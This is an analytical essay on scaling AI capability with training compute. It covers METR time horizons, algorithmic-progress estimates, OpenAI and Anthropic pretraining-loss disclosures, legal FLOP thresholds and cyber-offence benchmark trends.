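A larger λ makes experiments more productive, and a larger φ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as A rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^φ. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, so:

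g_A = (λ/φ) × g_E

If algorithms improve faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than experiments expand, and progress slows again. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months at recent rates of compute growth.

Finally, they assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g. Then:

g_H = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × g

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that can only happen if γ is also constant, which makes F a power law. The growth rate of horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of compute.

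In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving compute growth halves horizon growth, because a compute slowdown also slows algorithmic progress. They quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ at OpenAI, which would mean that algorithms contribute just under half of horizon growth. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about a quarter.

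The horizon's doubling time is ln 2 / g_H, so it doubles when the growth rate g_H halves. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year, horizons might double every seven months. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, its exponential rate halves, and if horizon growth slows in proportion, horizons double every 14 months. An agent with a four-hour horizon needs 5.4 doublings to reach 167 hours, or a month of human work. That would take just over three years at the original pace and more than six at the slower one.

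Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They projected a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the projected delay was seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

The assumption most open to challenge is that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, because OpenAI's staff has grown by only about 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%. But the model explicitly excludes feedback from AI systems doing research. If they start doing much of it, research labour could grow far faster than the number of staff, and horizon growth could speed up without extra compute.

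### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

If γ is constant, models with the same training recipe but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute.

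Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to all combinations of model family and benchmark but let each combination have its own starting level. That slope explained about 91% of the variation within the combinations (a partial R² of 0.906). The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same amount of text, so the 8-billion-parameter model saw far more text per parameter than is efficient. To correct for this, they replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, according to the Chinchilla formula. This raised the R² to 0.949.

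Their estimate of γ is about 0.454. Tenfold compute then multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling compute lengthens it by 37%.

The straight-line fit is encouraging, but it covers only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't call the test decisive. A slightly curved line fits even better (R² of 0.972) and implies diminishing gains from extra compute. With that curve, the projected delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. The researchers chose these families partly because they saw little distillation in them, but distillation within Llama 3.1 may still have made the slope look too shallow.

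The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, by rearranging the earlier equation:

g_A = g_H / γ − g_C

If horizons double every seven months, they grow 3.3-fold a year. With γ = 0.454, this requires effective compute to grow nearly 14-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold, algorithmic progress must account for the remaining factor of 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5 from the actual data, including gains from post-training. The 95% interval on their growth rate corresponds to 2-fold to 37-fold a year, and it is this wide partly because the estimate is so sensitive to γ. In the calculation above, a γ of 0.6 would give 1.8-fold algorithmic progress a year, and a γ of 0.35 would give 7.4-fold.

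### Steeper slopes across the whole field

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a rougher calculation by pairing METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from different developers. The fit is loose (R² of 0.73) and gives an exponent of 0.694, so doubling compute multiplies task length by about 1.6. Using only the four GPT models that have both a horizon and a compute estimate gives a closer fit and an exponent of 0.509.

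| What is being compared | Exponent | Effect of 10× compute | Effect of 2× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes within a family (Whitfill and colleagues) | 0.454 | 2.8× | 1.4× |
| Four GPT models | 0.509 | 3.2× | 1.4× |
| Models from many developers | 0.694 | 4.9× | 1.6× |
| OpenAI's total research compute over time (Whitfill and colleagues) | about 1 | about 10× | about 2× |

The lower rows include more algorithmic progress, since models with more compute tend to be newer unless they belong to the same family. If compute and algorithms both improved steadily, the slope across models would be:

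γ × (1 + g_A / g_C)

With γ = 0.454, fourfold compute growth and 3.5-fold algorithmic progress, the predicted slope is 0.86. The measured slope is lower, at 0.694, perhaps because errors in the compute estimates flatten the fitted line. The sample also includes models whose training compute doesn't follow the trend over time. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as the older GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

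The within-family slope is the right one for estimating the effect of making a training run ten times larger today, and it predicts a horizon about three times as long.

Task length followed release date more closely than training compute in the LessWrong data. One reader suggested that this was partly because the models in METR's data are mostly frontier models. If developers had trained models of many sizes, each with a sensible balance of parameters and data, compute would probably have predicted task length much better.

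### How precise the horizons are

A horizon has no upper limit, but METR needs enough long tasks to measure a long one. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes on the new set, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to over 12.

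The next version, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By then even the expanded set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A METR note by a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper lists further limits of the measure. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent estimates. Horizons also depend on the type of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while an employee's work often depends on knowing the project and the people involved.

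Time horizons projected from benchmarks can be much longer than those on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Because the METR figures are extrapolated, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from METR's measurements. It does suggest that multiplying a benchmark horizon by some power of compute won't predict the length of project a company can hand over to an agent.

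The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also bias the doubling time.

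Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The speed-up of 2024 and 2025

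Horizons grew faster in these two years, and this is a problem for the idea that they follow compute. METR gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, cutting the horizon's doubling time from 196 to 89 days would require compute to grow 2.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A developer that used to increase its compute fourfold a year would have to increase it about 21-fold a year. Training compute did not speed up nearly that much, and OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

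Part of the speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend. But even on the old tasks, horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024. The group of equally hard tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes doesn't account for the speed-up either. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, their rescaled results were almost identical to METR's chart.

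The main reply is that reinforcement learning compute was catching up with pretraining compute. At the growth rate Epoch AI cites, post-training compute would grow from about 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, while total training compute only doubled. With a within-family slope of 0.454, that doubling alone would lengthen horizons by 37%, so most of the gain must have come from using the compute in a new way. Readers of the *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* post noticed that two models trained this way, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above the line through the older GPT models.

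On this view, the gain can happen only once, because reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing faster than total training compute after it reaches the scale of pretraining. Horizons should then return to roughly their old pace of growth, from a higher starting point. Two years of doubling every 89 days instead of every 196 would still make horizons 22 times as long as they would otherwise have been, which is about two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

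### The 2026 horizons

If the argument is right, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027. Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes would grow to about 19 hours after a year at the old pace, or about 92 hours at the pace since 2024.

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

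A working week, or about 40 hours, lies between the two predictions and doesn't show which is right. An error of 2.3 times in either direction would put the true figure at 17 or 92 hours, almost exactly what the slow and fast trends predict. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is more informative because it is much closer to the 89 days measured since 2024 than to 196. So progress had not returned to the old pace by November 2026, though a trend fitted to several years of models would be slow to show a recent slowdown.

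A different measure points to further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress inside the company, partly with the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period already includes most of the reinforcement-learning boom. The horizon data don't show a second acceleration, but they cover the whole field and are less precise.

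METR thinks that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check the reasoning well because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without a matching increase in research effort.

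Reinforcement learning may therefore explain progress in 2024 and 2025 well but be a poor guide to later progress, if automated research took over as the one-time gain from reinforcement learning ran out. The effect of automated research would have to be large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall rate of progress requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast after several months, because the easier ideas run out sooner. Whitfill and colleagues excluded this feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, from their model. If it is as strong as METR believes, a slowdown in compute would delay longer horizons by less than Whitfill and colleagues projected, at least until a shortage of compute for experiments held the automated researchers back.

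## Why models trained with similar compute score differently

Models trained with similar compute can differ in agentic ability for two reasons. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to pretrain, so the same number of operations produces a better base model than it did a year earlier. They also improve the base model after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning. Outsiders had trouble separating the two effects at the leading companies because those companies rarely published their pretraining losses. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late 2026.

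### Efficiency as a shift of the curve

An efficiency gain moves the curve of score against log compute to the left. If new methods make training A times as efficient, a run of C FLOP scores what a run of A × C FLOP would have scored before:

new score(C) = old score(A × C)

Effective compute is A × C, where C is training compute and A is how many times more efficiently a model uses it. On a logarithmic compute axis, a gain of A shifts the curve left by log₁₀ A. In the earlier S-curve example, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 50%. A threefold efficiency gain raises that score to 72%, and a sixfold gain raises it to 83%.

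Published estimates mostly put the gain from algorithmic progress between threefold and sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about threefold a year from the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold. Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold, and Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, based on time horizons, lies in between.

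| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (2× to 37×) | 6.6 months |
| Amodei | 4× | 6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 4.6 months |

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because a performance threshold, a price and a guess don't measure the same quantity. The remaining differences also compound, so after three years a threefold annual gain multiplies effective compute by 27 and a sixfold annual gain by 216.

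All of these figures treat A as a single number that applies to training runs of any size, and that is disputed. Better data filtering might save the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. But a better architecture might make every further FLOP more valuable, in which case the new curve is steeper as well as further to the left. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−1.1α) with the new one. The efficiency gain is then:

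A ∝ C^0.1

If this method has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 2 at 10²² FLOP, it has the same effect as multiplying it by 5 at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer who tried the method only on small models would underestimate its benefit for large ones, and anyone who applied the factor of 5 to small models would overestimate how fast small models are improving.

### OpenAI's loss series

When compute and efficiency are uncertain, one option is to measure their combined result. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for using pretraining loss as this measure. He thinks the methods for giving models particular skills mostly draw on intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. On this view, a model that predicts text better should be more capable, however many FLOP it took to train.

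OpenAI measured its base models on held-out text from its own codebase. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-4's log-perplexity of about 0.91 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a log-perplexity of 0.761, which corresponds to 47%.

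The table lists these losses alongside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. The losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's reply.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of the base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
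| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

After GPT-4, the loss changed little for almost three years and then dropped steeply. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and that METR's range is roughly 4 to 10.

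Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was close to that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

Some of the flatness could be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the comparison understates the improvement. The held-out dataset is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Toby Ord suspects that the whole graph's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. None of this would easily explain a drop from 0.902 to 0.761, which is far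 larger than any earlier change after GPT-4.

The cause of the drop is more disputed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, attributes it to OpenAI fixing its pretraining after failing to scale it up for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the fix let OpenAI apply a backlog of improvements and use computing capacity it had already built up. If gw is right, much of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up, and the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. The timing fits this explanation well, but it would also fit a lasting increase in the pace of research that happened to begin with the same model.

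### Anthropic's series

Anthropic's losses come from a different dataset, so their direction can be compared with OpenAI's but their level can't. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview is the first model in a family larger than Anthropic's Opus models. The best internal model of November 2026 has a loss of 0.225.

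The loss therefore fell by about 0.020 a year up to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year from then until November, roughly twice as fast. Even this may exaggerate the speedup, because the last point is an unreleased model, while the earlier ones are plotted at their release dates. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Part of the reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This somewhat supports gw's explanation, because a company without a backlog would have less catching up to do.

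### The same loss with different scores

Pretraining loss can't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. This is Kaplan's main objection to Pachocki's proposal that companies use loss to agree on limits for AI development. Models from both of their companies are good examples of the problem.

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet (3.6 is the usual name for an updated 3.5) all have a loss of about 0.279. According to 机器之心, their AECI scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's public index gives o1 and o3 scores similar to their AECI scores, at 142.7 and 147.1, so the gain isn't specific to Anthropic's version of the index.

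Index points mean little by themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. With the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured within model families, tenfold compute lengthens the horizon by a factor of 2.8, or about 1.5 doublings, which is worth about 7.5 index points. This gives a rough compute-equivalent gain for each pair of models:

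| Comparison | Gain in AECI | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 10.5 points | about 25× |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 22 points | about 800× |

These conversions are loose, because they combine a slope from Llama and Qwen models with an approximate rule for a slightly different index. But they show how differently two models with equally good pretraining can score. Reinforcement learning used some extra compute. The companies have not said how much, but it must have been far less than 800 times the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

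The gain from reinforcement learning matters especially for agents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits it with dramatic improvements in mathematical reasoning and in the ability to pursue goals, for instance in software engineering. Training a model to predict the next token of a code file helps it somewhat to fix code, but gives it little practice at running tests, reading error messages and trying another fix.

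Kaplan's other example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained on a larger scale than o3. Its loss is clearly lower than o3's (0.876 against 0.902), but it scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the higher-scoring o3.

That is a good argument against using loss alone as a limit, but it doesn't show that loss is unimportant to capability. GPT-4.5 did not go through the reasoning training that o3 did. The fairer comparison is with GPT-4o, which didn't either, and there GPT-4.5's lower loss came with 10 more points:

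| | Loss about 0.90 | Loss 0.876 |
|---|---|---|
| Without large-scale reasoning training | GPT-4o: 127 | GPT-4.5: 137 |
| With it | o3: 149 | no model |

If the two effects added up, a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 would have scored about 159. It might have scored more if reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base, or less if both kinds of training improve some of the same abilities. Without a score for such a model, we can't tell which is right.

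### How much of capability loss explains

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the split on open models, whose base versions anyone can test. He took 19 reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He computed each base model's log-perplexity in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, using text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs. Then he fitted:

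ECI = a − b × log-perplexity + c × release date

A model whose base predicts text no better than last year's still scores about 6.9 points higher on ECI, Epoch AI's index (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The equation used for this estimate accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so gains at fixed perplexity, a measure of how well the base predicts text, were 52% as fast as overall progress (interval 35% to 75%).

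Ivanov's result was much the same for code, web text and other material. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's loss series is misleading because it comes from code and newer models train on more code. The split is harder to apply to closed models, because the date term includes anything that improved over time, including any growing tendency to train for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open models are trained for benchmarks more aggressively. Using only one developer's models also changes the estimate considerably, though 52% stays within the error bars.

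The split between gains from pre-training and gains from post-training probably changes over time. Post-training accounted for nearly all the improvement between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, but in 2026 pre-training loss also fell quickly.

Anthropic's recent models fit Pachocki's view better than the Sonnets do. 机器之心 gives both numbers for seven models of 2026:

| Anthropic model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
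| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line through these points accounts for about 90% of the variation in AECI, and each 0.01 fall in loss is associated with a gain of 5 to 6 points. But post-training also improved during those months, so part of the slope reflects that improvement rather than lower loss. Extending the line back to a loss of 0.279 gives an AECI of about 155, but the Sonnets with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5. This is a long extrapolation, but the direction of the gap is consistent with post-training having improved a great deal since then. Individual models also depart from the line. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 with almost no change in loss, and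 the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

OpenAI's 2026 figures show a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement. If loss drives capability, capability index scores should have accelerated too, but METR found no break at the corresponding time in either Epoch AI's index or its own. Three METR researchers suggest an explanation in a research note, summarised by Techkoll, that had less review than METR's usual reports. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and both indices let them use plenty. A model that reasons productively for longer can therefore score higher even if its base model has barely changed. OpenAI's index scores may have risen steadily because reasoning improved while loss was flat, and then loss improved while gains from reasoning slowed.

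This is plausible, but a second factor that nobody has measured separately could reconcile almost any two curves. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong comments, raises another possibility, that capability indices tend to produce straight lines because researchers design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train with the benchmarks in mind. If so, a real acceleration might not bend the line much.

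Loss has practical advantages over these indices because it doesn't run into a ceiling the way a benchmark does, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool but doubts that it would survive as a shared limit. 机器之心 reports his argument that a developer could make its loss look worse with little downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, since customers never buy pretraining loss. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could be as capable as any other model. Neither problem much affects the published series, which the companies collected before any limit depended on it.

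### OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times

The data on individual companies help explain the acceleration across the field. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before, with the break in April 2024. In another analysis, it found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The estimated date of the break is five months before reasoning models, the supposed cause, appeared, which is a reason to doubt the exact date. The evidence for the acceleration itself is stronger, because Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions after preparing the data in four ways, one of which corrects for the fact that more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

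nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that the break of 2024 was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast and took over the frontier, so the frontier's trend became OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no such break then. Theirs came in late 2025 and was also about twofold. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, it was improving slightly faster again after both, and it caught up.

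Each company sped up about twofold once, and whichever had done so came to define the frontier, so the frontier's pace did not double twice. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may simply be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. METR attributes most of Anthropic's speedup to AI systems helping with AI research. Nobody proposed this explanation for the earlier speedup, because agents in 2024 were not good enough to help.

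The loss series counts somewhat against nostalgebraist's explanation. Reinforcement learning doesn't lower pretraining loss, but Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between early 2025 and April 2026, and faster after that, so better pretraining must have contributed. Anthropic also got some of the gain from reasoning training well before late 2025, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost 8 points above 3.6 with the same loss. Still, the reasoning training in 3.7 may have been modest, with large-scale training coming later, and there are too few models on each side of the break to rule that out.

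METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but dprkay thinks a one-time jump from the larger Mythos models may explain part of it. When dprkay allowed for that jump, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, rather than about twice. Other ways of fitting the data gave similar figures, including 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently doubled. All of these fits are based on a few noisy data points.

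### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

When Anthropic disclosed the losses, Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread on the disclosure, reports that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

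"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from prices and hardware, replied in the thread that Mythos and Fable could well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. But he revised his figures for the earlier Opus 4 models. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, and now guesses 450 billion and 60. With the formula 6 × N × D:

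- old estimate: 6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- new estimate: 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A careful outsider thus judged that his own compute estimate for a single model family was off by about a factor of four. Unlike random noise, this kind of error affects the newest closed models most. It places them too far to the right on the compute axis, so a regression attributes to compute gains that came from better methods.

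Suppose a new model scores 15 index points above an older one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and that tenfold compute is worth 7.5 points with unchanged methods. If the new model took 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute explains 11 of the 15 points, and the remaining 4 correspond to a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. If it took 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compute explains 6.5 points, and the efficiency gain is nearly 14-fold. If researchers overestimate the new model's compute by some factor, they therefore underestimate algorithmic progress by the same factor.

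Efficiency estimates that rely on outsiders' figures for recent Claude models are therefore probably too low. This problem doesn't affect Whitfill and colleagues' slope, which comes from Llama and Qwen models with published sizes and token counts. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show directly how much of the 2026 drop came from larger runs, but OpenAI has not published that graph.

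### Legal thresholds in FLOP

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define the frontier models whose developers have safety obligations, as 机器之心 explains. If a model below that line can advance the frontier, the threshold no longer identifies the models lawmakers had in mind. Caputo (2025) had warned of a related problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Such laws largely assume that models become more capable through larger-scale pretraining, although developers were already turning to reasoning at the time of use.

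As training becomes more efficient, models trained with the same compute become more capable, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to greater capability each year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, developers can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold, they can do so after about 1.3 years. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, the level at which the EU already presumes systemic risk. A tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about one to two years of these gains. Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

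He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers still need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even when the final training run is modest. A threshold based on a company's total computing capacity would cover these developers, whom a threshold based on a single run might miss.

backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because inspectors have to find more clusters if a dangerous model takes less compute to train. Nesov replies that this depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed by a factor of 3. Training an equally capable model would then still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model as strong as Fable 5.2 would take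 more.

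## Cyber-offence scores across models

A compute threshold is a good stand-in for hacking ability only if cyber-offence scores follow training compute. Among frontier models, these scores have risen with general capability. But in the best controlled comparison, training small open models on a few thousand examples of security work raised their scores about as much as a fourfold increase in pretraining compute.

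### Cybench from 10% to 100%

Scores on Cybench, the set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, and scores rose steeply in the second half of 2025.

The S-curve accounts for some of that steepness. In log-odds, 10% is −2.2, 25% is −1.1 and 82% is 1.5, so models gained 1.1 in 2024 and 2.6 in 2025. If the late-2024 score was instead 35%, the best score when the AI Digest forecasting survey opened, the gains were 1.6 and 2.1, much closer to steady progress. The two late-2024 scores may differ because some older scores in Irregular's data were corrected downward for contamination (the models had seen the tasks in training).

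Cybench can no longer separate the best models. *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's own tests, lists 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure limits. The notes give the Opus 4.6 score as pass@1 averaged over 30 trials per task, so nearly every attempt must have succeeded. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) describes it as pass@30, which would be a much weaker result because each task would need only one success in 30 tries.

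Cybench's tasks come from public competitions, so newer models could have been trained on the solutions. Irregular also has private tasks that can't have been in the training data. On the hard ones, the best models' average score was near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Contamination therefore can't explain the whole surge on Cybench. But Irregular's scaffolds changed over the same period, and it attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and tools.

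### How fast cyber time horizons grow

AISI measures cyber progress with time horizons, as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of security task that a model completes 80% of the time with a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

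Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, compared with 4.7 for the full set, so the trend doesn't depend on one release. The human times are less reliable because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

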